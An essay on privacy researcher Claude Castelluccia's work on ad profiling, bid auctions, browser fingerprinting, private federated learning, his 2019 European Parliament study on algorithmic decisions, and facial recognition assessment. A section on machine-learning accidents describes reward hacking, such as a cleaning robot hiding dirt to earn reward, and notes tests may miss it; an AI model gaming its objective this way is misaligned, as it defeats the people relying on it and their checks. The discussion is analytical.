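# Claude Castelluccia on regulating algorithmic decision-making in Europe

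## His research on tracking and inference, and how it led to policy

Claude Castelluccia is a computer scientist who works on privacy and security in Grenoble at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. He is also one of the few researchers in his field to have become heavily involved in policy. He co-wrote a 2019 study on algorithmic decisions for the European Parliament and later sat on the board of the French data protection authority.

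Castelluccia worked on computer networks before he turned to privacy. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Claude Castelluccia*, begins in 1993 with a paper on lost speech packets and continues for years with mobile networks and wireless sensors. His 2008 thesis at the Grenoble Institute of Technology is titled, in translation, "From mobility to network security". Papers on what web searches disclose about people follow from 2010. Inria set up a team for such work, Privatics, in 2013, and Castelluccia headed it from 1 July 2014 to 31 October 2019, according to the team's entry in the national register of research units (RNSR), *PRIVATICS Modèles, architectures et outils pour la protection de la vie privée*.

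The CNIL is France's independent data protection authority. It is governed by a college of 18 members and can inspect organisations, order them to change their practices and fine them. Much of its work is enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, and must tell people what happens to their data. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and safeguards.

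Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. A name is personal data, and so can be the number in a cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a browser. Researchers can measure how much information it takes to make someone identifiable, and what else can be inferred about them once they are.

### What a stream of ads gives away

In 2012 Google kept a list of interests for each browser that visited sites carrying its ads, and chose ads to match. The list used categories such as Sport or, more narrowly, Football, and users could look up their own. In *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (2012), Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran asked whether somebody who saw only a user's ads could infer that user's list.

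The researchers simulated an employee who follows her private interests at home and keeps to work sites at the office, where her employer can watch the network. They collected lists of the sites 40 volunteers had visited over two days. To simulate the employee's browsing at home, they opened each volunteer's first 30 sites in a browser, 15 times each, until Google had built a profile. On average, the profile held 18 categories under six or seven broad headings. They then simulated her work browsing by using the same browser to visit 15 sites on a subject missing from the profile, such as cars, and recorded the ads.

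Most of those ads were useless to someone spying on the employee. An ad for tyres on a page about cars matches the page, so the researchers threw out every ad that shared a category with the page around it, along with ads that Google showed to everyone. About 30% remained, or some 17 ads per person. The researchers ran these through Google's own system for categorising web pages, which labelled an ad for a car-hire firm as Travel, for example. The resulting list of categories was their guess at what the employee did at home.

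For broad headings, 79% of the guesses from ads were right, and they covered 58% of the real profile. Guesses from the visited sites alone were right 14% of the time and covered 9%, though this comparison favors the ads because the researchers had picked sites that did not fit the person. For exact categories, only 13% of the guesses were right, and they covered 12% of the profile. The employer would therefore mostly learn that she cares about travel, not that she wants a beach. But on one sample profile, which also included job listings and adoption, the ads alone revealed "Dating & Personals". The filter keeps ads of this kind, such as a dating ad on a page about cars, even though they look harmless.

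The employer could read the ads because Google then sent them over the network unencrypted. Encryption now mostly prevents this, but other parties, such as browser extensions, can still see ads, and inferring personal details from them has become easier. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a stream of ads is enough for detailed profiling from outside the platform. The researchers used a large language model to make the inferences, according to Help Net Security's *Privacy risks sit inside the ads that fill your social media feed*. They present this as the first empirical evidence of its kind, which gives the 2012 paper too little credit.

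### The price of a visit

Olejnik, Tran and Castelluccia, in *Selling Off Privacy at Auction* (2014), studied the market that places online ads. When a page with an advertising slot loads, an ad exchange sends a request to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The request typically contains the address of the page, part of the visitor's IP address and an identifier for the visitor. Bidders reply with a price, and the winner's ad appears, generally within a tenth of a second. Bidders can also match the exchange's identifier to their own cookie and add the visit to whatever file they already hold on that person. Even bidders that lose the auction receive the request, which creates a privacy problem.

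In June 2013 the team gave colleagues and friends, mostly researchers and students in France, a browser plug-in that detected these auctions, and kept 100 profiles of at least 70 sites each. The team estimated that three large bidders could each learn about 11% of a person's browsing history this way on average, and up to 27% for some people. Nobody outside an exchange can see who receives its requests, so the team assumed that every company that had won an auction on an exchange received all of that exchange's requests. That assumption could overstate the leak, but the plug-in also missed some auctions entirely, so Olejnik and colleagues think the true leak is larger.

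About a quarter of the winning prices passed through the browser in readable form, so the team could create artificial users and see what advertisers paid to reach them. Advertisers paid 41 cents per thousand ads for a user with no browsing history, 58 cents for one who had visited only one kind of site, and $1.20 for one who had also looked at five products on a jewellery site. They paid $1.17 for a user who had looked at the jewellery and nothing else, so the rest of the history added almost nothing once bidders knew what somebody wanted to buy.

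These sums averaged less than $0.0005 per visit, and part of that paid for the advertising space. People in an earlier survey had valued the disclosure of their presence on a website at €7. For *To bid or not to bid?*, Olejnik and Castelluccia later collected 17,289 winning bids for real and heavily profiled users, and the average was still only $0.0012. At such prices nobody in the chain has a financial reason to collect less data, which is an argument for setting the limits by law.

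### Recognising a browser by its extensions

The third experiment did not need an advertising company. In April 2017, Gulyás, Bielova, Castelluccia and colleagues set up a website that checked which extensions visitors had added to their browsers and which of 60 other sites they had logged into (*To Extend or not to Extend*, 2018). Visitors do not notice either check. Many Chrome extensions contain files, such as an icon, that any web page may load. If a script requests AdBlock's icon and it loads, AdBlock is installed. To detect a login, the script requests an image from the other site that loads only if the visitor is signed in there.

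The final sample had 16,393 people. Among the 3,919 Chrome users with at least one detectable extension and one detectable login, 89% had a combination that nobody else in the sample shared. Across the whole sample, many of whom had nothing to detect, the figure was 35%. Checking all of the roughly 13,000 extensions took about 30 seconds, too slow for a real tracker, but checking a well-chosen 485 gave almost the same result in 625 milliseconds.

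Extensions and logins can also reveal personal details about a user, which a screen size or a list of plug-ins mostly does not. In an interview with the CNIL's innovation laboratory, which Delcroix (2017) published as *An Inria research project tries to uncover how websites can dig into...*, the team pointed out that a Bible-reading extension can reveal a user's religion and that logins can reveal an interest in dating or a worry about health. A login to a company intranet can reveal the user's employer.

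The percentages may not hold for internet users in general. The visitors came through forums, social media and press coverage of science and technology, so they were probably more careful about privacy than most people and had more unusual sets of extensions. The share of unique users also falls as the sample grows. Gulyás and colleagues cite a study of about two million browser fingerprints in which only a third were unique, whereas research from 2010 had found 95%. Too few people returned to the site for the team to learn how long a combination lasts, which a tracker would need to know. The 89% is therefore better read as a warning about the technique than as a share of all internet users. Still, a site that can recognise a browser on its next visit has singled someone out without needing a name, and under the GDPR that can be enough to make the data personal.

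The team also found that extensions that block trackers make their users easier to recognise, because relatively few people install them. They still judged that the extensions do more good than harm, and called on browser makers and regulators to ensure that every browser includes such blocking from the start. They based this demand on "privacy by default", a principle of the GDPR, which had come into application that year.

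### Models that leak their training data

Castelluccia's later technical work deals with another kind of leak, from machine-learning models. A model adjusts millions of numerical parameters to fit its training examples and can memorise some of them in the process. An attacker who studies the model, or the updates computers exchange while training it, can sometimes tell whether a given person's record was in the data, and in some cases can reconstruct the record.

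Hospitals could make better predictions if they pooled their patient records, but they have good reasons not to. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without pooling the records. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which combines them. These changes can still reveal information about the records.

Differential privacy addresses that second problem by adding random noise, so that the result looks almost the same whether or not any one person's record was used. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, the ratio Pr[A(D) = O] / Pr[A(D′) = O] for the output O exceeds e^ε with probability at most δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, including one patient's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7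 times as likely, except with probability at most δ. With ε = 4, the factor is about 55.

In *Privacy-Preserving and Bandwidth-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021), Kerkouche, Ács, Castelluccia and colleagues combined the two methods to predict which patients would die in hospital. They used records of about 1.2 million admissions to 314 American hospitals, and only information from the first day. In each of 300 rounds, three randomly chosen hospitals trained the model. Each hospital capped the influence of any single patient, added noise, and sent one bit per parameter to indicate whether it should go up or down. The server then moved every parameter a small fixed step in the direction chosen by the majority. Sending one bit instead of 32 cut the traffic from 56 megabytes per hospital to under 2.

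About 3% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 97% of the time but useless. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All records on one server, no protection | 0.76–0.77 |
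| Federated learning | 0.73–0.74 |
| Federated, one bit per parameter | 0.68–0.70 |
| One bit, differential privacy with ε = 4 | 0.65–0.66 |
| One bit, differential privacy with ε = 2 | 0.64–0.66 |
| One bit, differential privacy with ε = 1 | 0.63–0.64 |

The most private model loses roughly half of the unprotected central model's advantage over chance, which falls from about 0.27 to 0.14. Kerkouche and colleagues call this loss moderate, which is generous. Compression does not explain the loss, since sending full updates with the same privacy guarantee did no better. Research on the task continues, for instance in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), which cites the 2021 paper.

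Newer and much larger models still memorise some of their training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, had memorised a few books almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, though the models they tested had not memorised most books. The result does not transfer directly to hospitals, because a famous book appears many times in training data, while a patient's file may appear only once.

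Differential privacy hides whether a patient's record helped to train the model. It was never meant to stop an insurer from applying the finished model to that patient, or to someone who never gave any data, so protection against that kind of use has to come from rules.

### From surveillance to manipulation

According to the short biography in Delcroix's August 2017 interview, Castelluccia's main aim was to understand how governments and companies use the internet "to influence and manipulate people". None of the experiments above is about manipulation, but he made the connection in an essay, *From Dataveillance to Datapulation* (Castelluccia, 2020). He starts from "dataveillance", surveillance through data, and coins "datapulation" for what he thinks comes after it. He defines datapulation as personalised, information-based manipulation that aims to change people's attitudes or behaviour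 with malicious intent or against their own interests.

The essay treats the mind as a security engineer would treat a computer under attack. The attacker cannot get inside, but can control some of the inputs, observe the outputs and adapt. The attacker first learns about the target, which Castelluccia classes as an attack on confidentiality, then uses that knowledge to bias a decision or cause confusion. This can involve giving the person false or selective information, or exploiting an emotion or a bias. The attacker can also make it harder for people to do what they already intend, as when a company buries its privacy settings. Castelluccia concludes that technical defences will not be enough and that lawmakers should probably ban some manipulative techniques and regulate online targeting and profiling. He concedes that someone must first define manipulation, which leaves a significant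 gap in his proposal.

His own experiments support the first half of this, showing that outsiders can learn a good deal about people from small amounts of data. They do not show that anyone can use this knowledge to change people's minds, because none of them measured decisions. None is among the essay's 30 references. The auction prices are the closest he comes to such evidence. Advertisers paid almost three times as much for a browser that had been used to look at jewellery, so they evidently expected to gain from the information. But somebody who has just looked at five pieces of jewellery may well buy one without further persuasion. The price also depended on competition. When the team blocked most of the competing trackers, the same kind of browser sold for 44 cents.

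For the second half, Castelluccia relies on other people's experiments, which fit his definition unevenly. In one, Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 users, and those who saw more negative items wrote more negative posts. He takes this to show that emotion affects decisions, but the experiment measured posts, not decisions. In another, changing the order of search results shifted the preferences of undecided voters. This was manipulation, but it did not require a profile of each voter. The study that fits best won votes for a candidate by blending the candidate's face with the participant's own, though this required a photograph rather than browsing history. He also presents Cambridge Analytica, the firm that claimed to target voters by personality, as proof of how powerful such attacks are, although the headline of the newspaper article he cites on it ends "many scoff".

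The step from profiling to manipulation is plausible, but in 2020 it rested more on assumption than on evidence. Castelluccia was not the only one to take it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had already discussed targeted advertising as a threat in elections as well as in shops in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They drew on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned in 2014 that companies would learn to exploit the limits of each consumer's ability to look after their own interests.

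Daniel Susser and Vincent Grimaldi make a case that does not depend on the missing evidence. They argue that research on whether automated influence works has neglected the harms it does even when it fails. Castelluccia's measurements support that argument better than the one in his own essay. For example, an employer who learns from an ad that an employee is looking for another job can act on it, whether or not the ad ever sold her anything.

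## The 2019 study for the European Parliament

Castelluccia had proposed rules for software that makes decisions about people before he published that essay. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (2019), he and Daniel Le Métayer, a fellow researcher at Inria, reviewed the subject for the European Parliament. Eva Kaili, a Greek member who chaired Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), requested the study, according to Kritikos (2019) in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*. She also requested a companion study on governance.

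The study is a literature review that concentrates on technical questions, because the authors thought that most reports on artificial intelligence dealt with its effects on society and neglected the technology. Much of the research they drew on was so recent that it had not yet been peer-reviewed. A disclaimer makes the authors solely responsible for the content, so the opinions are theirs and not Parliament's.

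### Risks and requirements

The study defines an algorithmic decision system (ADS) as an algorithm that makes or supports decisions, together with its parameters, its context of use and any training data. One of its main examples is COMPAS, which some American courts use to predict from a questionnaire whether a defendant will commit further crimes. The context matters because the same kind of score can help decide whether someone is kept in jail before trial or released on parole.

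Some of the risks are intended, as when a system serves its operator's interests but harms other people. Others are accidental, as when the navigation app Waze annoys residents by sending drivers through their streets to save time. A system can also make an error, such as putting a traveller on a no-fly list because a suspect has the same name. Testing can catch such errors, but it will not catch harm that the operator intends, so somebody also has to ask whether the system's purpose is acceptable.

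Any software should be safe and secure and should protect privacy. Castelluccia and Le Métayer add two groups of requirements for an ADS. Intrinsic requirements are properties of the algorithm itself, seen as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs in its context of use. The main one is fairness, which they define as the absence of undesirable bias. Extrinsic requirements concern whether people can understand how the inputs lead to the outputs, and there are two ways to help them:

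- **Transparency** means making the code available, along with the design documents, parameters and training data. Disclosure to auditors alone is enough.
- **Explainability** means providing explanations, which takes more than disclosing the system. A global explanation covers the whole system, for instance the criteria a bank uses and their weights. A local one covers a single result, such as why the bank refused a particular loan.

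Accountability applies to both groups. The study uses the researcher Reuben Binns's definition, under which one party must justify its conduct to another and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. A bank could therefore have to both prove that its system does not discriminate and explain a refusal.

### Accidents in machine learning

The chapter on technical problems begins with safety, and here the authors draw on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. An accident in this sense is unintended and harmful behaviour that arises because the designers specified the wrong objective, took too little care over the learning process or made some other mistake in building the system. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

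- It knocks over a vase, because nothing in its objective protects vases (negative side effects).
- It covers dirt with something it cannot see through, and so earns its reward without cleaning (reward hacking).
- It has to learn to treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although checking its every decision would cost too much (scalable oversight).
- It tries putting a mop in an electrical socket to find out what happens (unsafe exploration).
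- It learned to clean in factories and does badly in offices (distributional change).

Partial remedies include penalising a system for its effects on its surroundings, capping its reward or letting it explore only in simulation. Castelluccia and Le Métayer point out that penalties work only for accidents that someone anticipated. They ask, at a minimum, for extensive testing before any large-scale deployment, accountability that includes the possibility of independent audits, and some form of human oversight.

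They set aside the risk of machines surpassing human intelligence as too speculative to be useful "at this stage". Their real-world example is a fatal 2016 crash in which the sensors of a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Extensive testing might have caught that failure. Testing is a weaker safeguard against reward hacking, because a system that earns its reward without doing the intended task may do equally well on a test that measures the same thing.

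### Three ways to explain a result

Without access to the code, one can only examine how a system's outputs respond to its inputs. The study's main example of this black-box approach is LIME, a method from 2016. Suppose a model has diagnosed a patient with flu. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of symptoms, to the outputs, giving more weight to the records closest to the original. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, x) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g departs from the real model f around the patient x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The result might be that headache and sneezing counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

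In his own experiments with ads, Castelluccia also inferred what a hidden system was doing from its output. The study describes a similar tool, AdFisher, which simulates people browsing the web and compares the ads they receive. Its developers found that simulated men saw ads for highly paid jobs more often than simulated women with the same profile.

The white-box approach requires access to the model. In relevance propagation, a method for neural networks, the analyst works backwards from the final score through the layers. At each layer, the analyst divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The shares that reach the input show which parts of an image or entries in a record mattered most.

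The constructive approach is to design the system from the start so that people can understand it. A generalised additive model, for example, adds up separate curves, one per feature: score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … Anyone can plot each curve to see how that feature affects the score. An extended version also includes pairs of features that act together. Researchers used it to predict deaths from pneumonia, and the model rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which contradicts medical common sense. A doctor who can see such a rule can question it before it harms anyone. However, these models cannot represent more complicated combinations of features, which can make them less accurate.

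No method gives an explanation that is both complete and simple. A perfectly faithful explanation of a complex system would be as complex as the system, according to the study, and a partial one can mislead. When Facebook told users why they were seeing an ad, it named only one attribute, the most common rather than the most informative.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it by a different standard, saying that a high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were accurate, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect system cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

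Castelluccia and Le Métayer report her result without the formula, but it takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR (false negative rate) the share of those reoffenders that the system misses, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its high-risk ratings that prove right. Among N people, the system correctly flags p(1−FNR)N. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

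FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The figures below are an added illustration and do not come from COMPAS. The system is equally good at finding reoffenders in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (p) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Correctly flagged (FNR = 0.2) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (PPV = 0.8) | 100 | 40 |
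| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as such a person in group B. To lower group A's rate of these mistaken ratings to 5% while keeping its high-risk ratings equally reliable, the system would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%.

The study concludes that experts can define the options precisely but that the choice between them is a matter of public policy. This is right but incomplete, because the example takes the rates of reoffending as given. In practice, those rates come from police and court records, and the study warns that more police checks in a neighbourhood lead to more reported crime there. A legislature that picks a definition of fairness will still have to decide how far to trust the data. Until the legislature makes that choice, whoever builds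 or buys the system will make it.

### What the authors proposed

Castelluccia and Le Métayer group their policy options under five headings. They focus mostly on procedure because they think positions on substance should come from public debate rather than from experts.

The first group of recommendations is about knowledge. Besides more research and better training for engineers, the study recommends giving researchers access, under strict confidentiality, to large datasets held by private companies, on the ground that these are "data of public interest". It also recommends that the law make clear that anyone may reverse-engineer an ADS to analyse it, explain it or detect bias. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets already permits people to observe and test a publicly available product, but a company can forbid this in its terms of use. The study describes this loophole, but its recommendation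 mentions only trade secrets and intellectual property. Unless lawmakers also overrode such terms, a company could still sue a researcher for breach of contract. Castelluccia had a professional interest here, as much of his own work consisted of testing other people's systems from outside.

Public debate comes second. It should involve experts in all disciplines, policymakers, professionals, campaign groups and the general public, and cover whether to use an ADS at all, for example in criminal sentencing.

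Under its third heading, legislation, the study advises against new rules until people have understood the problem, debated it and found existing law insufficient. It identifies possible gaps in liability for self-driving cars and in transparency requirements for courts and medicine. It also recommends keeping two kinds of institution separate: ethics committees, which would organise debate and publish recommendations across all sectors, and bodies within each sector, which would certify and oversee particular systems and could sanction operators. Medicine, for instance, already has a long tradition of certifying devices, which could extend to diagnostic software.

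The fourth group consists of tools. Most developers are not experts in privacy or fairness, and the authors doubt that written guides will be enough. They call for methods that cover the whole development process, tests that a certification body could also use, and explanations that users can interact with.

The last group contains the most concrete proposal. Nobody should deploy an ADS without an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) unless the system clearly has no significant effect on people's lives, as with a chess computer. The idea came from the AI Now Institute in New York, where Dillon Reisman and colleagues had proposed it for public agencies in 2018. Castelluccia and Le Métayer would extend most of it to sensitive private systems. Their AIA goes through these questions:

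1. **Is the system legitimate?** This covers the purpose, such as sentencing people partly on a prediction of future crimes. It also covers the technique, since machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, and the criteria, such as an insurer's use of genetic data.
2. **How good is it?** The assessment should examine fairness, privacy, security, accuracy and other relevant properties, and justify the choice wherever they conflict.
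3. **How does it fit in with the people around it?** Transparency and explainability should be the default, and an operator that wants to restrict them must justify this. Trade secrets or the risk of manipulation can limit what the public sees, but not what independent reviewers see. People must be able to challenge decisions.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) should also consider the risks of not using the system, since human decision-makers have biases of their own. It would go further than the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which does not have to be published or reviewed by outsiders. The study calls the lack of these requirements a major weakness.

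They also encourage certification by independent bodies, and would allow for making it mandatory in areas such as justice and healthcare.

The AIA is hard to reconcile with the advice against hasty legislation, because a duty on almost every operator of a consequential system would require a law. It is also only an outline. The authors left the method of assessment to the future ethics committees or oversight bodies, though a year later they developed one for facial recognition. They do not specify who decides that a system has no significant effect. If operators decide, those with the most to hide have a reason to claim the exemption.

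### Can accountability work without good explanations?

The study ranks accountability above transparency and explainability for protecting individuals. Most people cannot read source code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Explanations are easier to use, but the person affected has to obtain one, understand it and then contest the decision. Discrimination may also become visible only when somebody compares many cases. Accountability instead requires the operator to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Large enough sanctions also give operators an incentive to design the system carefully from the start.

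The law in 2019 supported this view. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers disagreed about whether the regulation gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. Castelluccia and Le Métayer leaned towards thinking it does, partly because a right to contest a decision means little without an explanation. They doubted that the right to an explanation would be effective, since an operator might avoid it by adding a token human check. Courts have since ruled on some of these questions.

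Accountability depends on what an auditor can find out, and the authors admit that explanation methods were still immature. Some remain so. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines methods, such as LIME, that explain single results after the fact. It concludes that nothing tangible follows from such an explanation unless the developer also asserts that the system's decision rule is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases. On that basis, current methods are unsuitable for audits. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that a person who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

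An auditor can learn a good deal about a system even without explanations. In one experiment that Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite, researchers ran photographs through three commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, without needing to know how the systems worked. An auditor can also change one entry in a loan application to see whether the decision changes, attack the system to test its security, or look for groups missing from the training data.

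A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so nobody can measure directly how often it was wrong about them. An applicant also cannot learn from a statistical test why the bank refused her, although accountability, as Binns describes it, includes giving people such reasons.

The ranking therefore holds up better for detecting discrimination against groups than for justice in a single case. It also needs a qualification. The authors want auditors to have access to source code and training data, and by their own definition that is transparency. What they are really ranking second is disclosure to people who cannot use it. The weight they give to auditors makes sense in view of Loomis v. Wisconsin, in which a state supreme court accepted the use of a COMPAS score in sentencing although the developer kept its weights secret. (The study wrongly adds that the US Supreme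 Court confirmed this decision. It declined to hear the case.)

The constructive approach looks best for explaining single cases, because an additive model is its own explanation. Castelluccia and Le Métayer call explainability an absolute requirement for systems used by doctors and judges. They ask whether the law should forbid systems that cannot meet this requirement, but leave the question open.

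### The companion study

The European Parliamentary Research Service published the second study, *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency*, in April 2019. Its main author was Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham. The study also recommends impact assessments, but Reisman was one of Koene's co-authors, so this is not independent support for the idea.

The two studies differ most in their proposals for companies. Castelluccia and Le Métayer would require an AIA for nearly any system with a significant effect on people. Koene's team would require one throughout the public sector, but considered the cost disproportionate for most private uses. Among companies, only those whose systems could do severe and irreversible harm would have to carry out an AIA, and they could submit it to the regulator in confidence. For irreversible harm of medium severity, companies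 would accept strict liability, paying for damage even if they were not at fault. They could reduce that liability by having the system certified.

Koene's team also wanted one new regulator specialising in algorithms. It would classify systems by risk, investigate suspected violations, approve or reject the most sensitive uses and advise existing authorities. A single regulator could notice that a hiring tool and a credit score share the same flaw, which separate sectoral bodies might miss. Castelluccia and Le Métayer partly address this problem with a common pool of experts for all the sectoral bodies. Only Koene's team proposed a permanent global forum on the governance of algorithms.

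Under the companion study's more careful approach to exemptions, a public authority that decides not to assess a system would have to publish that decision, and the public could challenge it. This would close much of the gap in Castelluccia and Le Métayer's proposal, at least for governments.

Strict liability is the weaker part of the companion study. It spares victims from proving fault, but they must still know that an algorithm harmed them. A woman who isn't shown a job ad because of her sex will not know to sue. Castelluccia and Le Métayer made the same objection to relying on a right to explanation, and it is a good reason to prefer their proposal for a broader duty to assess systems before anyone uses them.

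## Facial recognition and contact tracing in 2020

The 2019 study called for an impact assessment before anyone deployed a consequential ADS, but did not specify a method. Castelluccia and Le Métayer developed one for facial recognition in *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* (2020), and published a conference version as *Position Paper* (2020). During the pandemic that year, Castelluccia's team led Inria's work on France's contact-tracing protocol, and other researchers examined his own team's work for faults.

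Facial recognition compares images of faces. It can authenticate someone, as when a phone checks a face against its owner's stored picture before unlocking. It can identify someone, as when police search a database to put a name to a suspect's face. It can also track someone from camera to camera without knowing who they are. People cannot easily change their faces, and a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person noticing, so the only way to refuse facial recognition on a street full of cameras is to avoid the street.

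San Francisco and several other American cities had already stopped their own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The mayor of Nice complained that he had the software but could not use it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer thought people in such debates confused objections to the technology with objections to particular systems, and facts with political opinions.

### Four tests

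Under their method, an assessor applies four tests to a project in order and can stop if the project fails one.

1. **Purpose.** Is the goal legitimate and important enough, however the project pursues it?
2. **Means.** Would the strategy achieve the goal, whatever the technology?
3. **Facial recognition.** Is the technology a proportionate way to carry out the strategy, assuming that it is accurate, unbiased and secure?
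4. **Implementation.** Is the actual system good enough in the place where people will use it?

At each step the assessor also compares the proposal with alternatives. The GDPR's DPIA comes afterwards, as a separate exercise.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer illustrate the tests with an invented project to prevent terrorist attacks on trains. Few people would object to that purpose, though the assessor should still ask whose interests it serves and whether it is a priority. The means is to let travellers onto the platform only if their faces match the photograph linked to a valid ticket and do not appear in a police database. This does badly on the second test, because an attacker may have a ticket and no police record, or may work for the railway. X-raying luggage, as airports do, would serve the purpose better and let people travel anonymously, although they would have to queue longer. Strictly,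 the project should stop here unless its sponsors change the means.

If the assessment went on to the third test, the assessor would assume that the cameras never make a mistake. This is useful because it leaves only the objections that would still hold if the technology improved. Perfect recognition would work at the gate. Staff could also scan a code on the ticket that brings up the traveller's photograph, but this would be slower and probably cost more. The larger worry is that the gates would spread to buses and the metro, then to cinemas and shopping centres, until nobody could move around anonymously. A real project to install facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, failed at this step when the CNIL objected that a badge would be enough.

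The fourth test again concerns errors. A recognition system gives each possible match a confidence score, and its operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. Amazon recommended 99% for police use of its Rekognition system and 80% for less critical uses. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people pass through the station gates each day and ten of them are on the police list. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent traveller in 1,000 would stop about 100 innocent people a day. A higher threshold would reduce that number but let more wanted people through. Error rates also vary with lighting, camera angle and the group a person belongs to, so the authors want them measured in the field as well as in the laboratory.

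France's interior ministry developed ALICEM, an app that let people prove their identity online. Users scanned their passport and filmed their own face, and a government server compared the video with the passport photograph. Combining something people own with something they are is standard security practice, so the means was sound. The CNIL objected that users had no alternative and therefore could not consent freely, which the ministry could have fixed by offering one. Castelluccia and Le Métayer added a technical objection. Free software can put one person's face on a video of another, and in experiments recognition systems accepted such fakes more than 84% of the time. Somebody with a stolen passport might therefore obtain a digital identity in the victim's name. This attack was plausible but unproven against ALICEM, because the experiments used other systems. Castelluccia and Le Métayer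 also questioned why the video had to leave the phone, which could probably have made the comparison itself.

Throughout, participants have to state what kind of argument they are making. Some claims are established, such as the finding that many systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Researchers could test other claims, such as those about the benefits for police, but have not tested them enough. The rest are political, such as the claim that rules should not hold back innovation. The mayor of Nice had asked whether people should die for the sake of individual freedoms when technology could prevent it. His question combines a testable claim, that the software would prevent attacks, with a political judgement about what that would be worth. Sorting arguments this way cannot settle the judgement, but he would have to produce evidence for the claim.

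### The risk of gradual spread

Castelluccia and Le Métayer take no position on facial recognition in general. They want a public debate first, which could lead to a total or partial ban. They would apply the four tests to individual projects only if the debate did not lead to a total ban.

There is a good reason for this order. France created its national DNA database in 1998 for people convicted of extremely serious offences, and by 2018 it held nearly three million profiles. Gradual extensions like this rarely meet much opposition, because the benefits are immediate and the harms vague. The third test includes a question about likely extensions, but an assessor examining one project is badly placed to answer it. The comparison with alternatives can make matters worse. Its usual benchmark is the existing situation, so assessors compare each extension with whatever the previous one made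 normal. A series of small extensions could therefore all pass, even if nobody would have accepted them together.

A legal limit can catch some of what case-by-case analysis misses. On 30 January 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled against the city of Nice, which had used algorithms to detect parked vehicles, not faces, in images from cameras at school entrances. According to the Conseil d'État's *Nice*, a notice on the ruling, the law permits video surveillance of public places but does not authorise algorithms to analyse the images systematically and automatically. In its summary, the court treats this as a matter of principle, since the law does not permit a practice merely by not mentioning it. A city therefore cannot add such analysis to its cameras just because it seems harmless.

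Parliament can still give permission, and it too can do so in small steps. Nice tried facial recognition at its 2019 carnival. It later bought different video-analysis software for a trial under a 2023 law on the Olympics, according to its defence in an order of the Tribunal administratif. An amendment before the Assemblée nationale used that trial as the model for algorithmic cameras in shops. Systems that don't identify faces can also be dangerous. In the United States, the company Flock has a network of 120,000 cameras that identify vehicles, and cases of misuse multiplied in 2026, as Chatellier (2026) reports in *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*. Castelluccia and Le Métayer had warned that facial recognition is only one of many ways to identify and profile people. A ban limited to faces, or limits such as those the AI Act later placed on biometric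 identification, would not cover the other methods.

### ROBERT and StopCovid

On 8 April 2020, two French ministers announced work on StopCovid, an app that would tell people if they had been near someone with Covid-19. Inria led the project, as its head explained in Sportisse (2020). That month, Inria and Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, published ROBERT, the protocol the app would use. They presented it as a collective work. Inria and Fraunhofer AISEC's *ROBust and privacy-presERving proximity Tracing protocol*, on the project's page, credits Castelluccia's team, Privatics, with leading Inria's side. His own contribution is hard to separate from the team's, but he was the contact author of ROBERT's successor, DESIRE, which came out in May.

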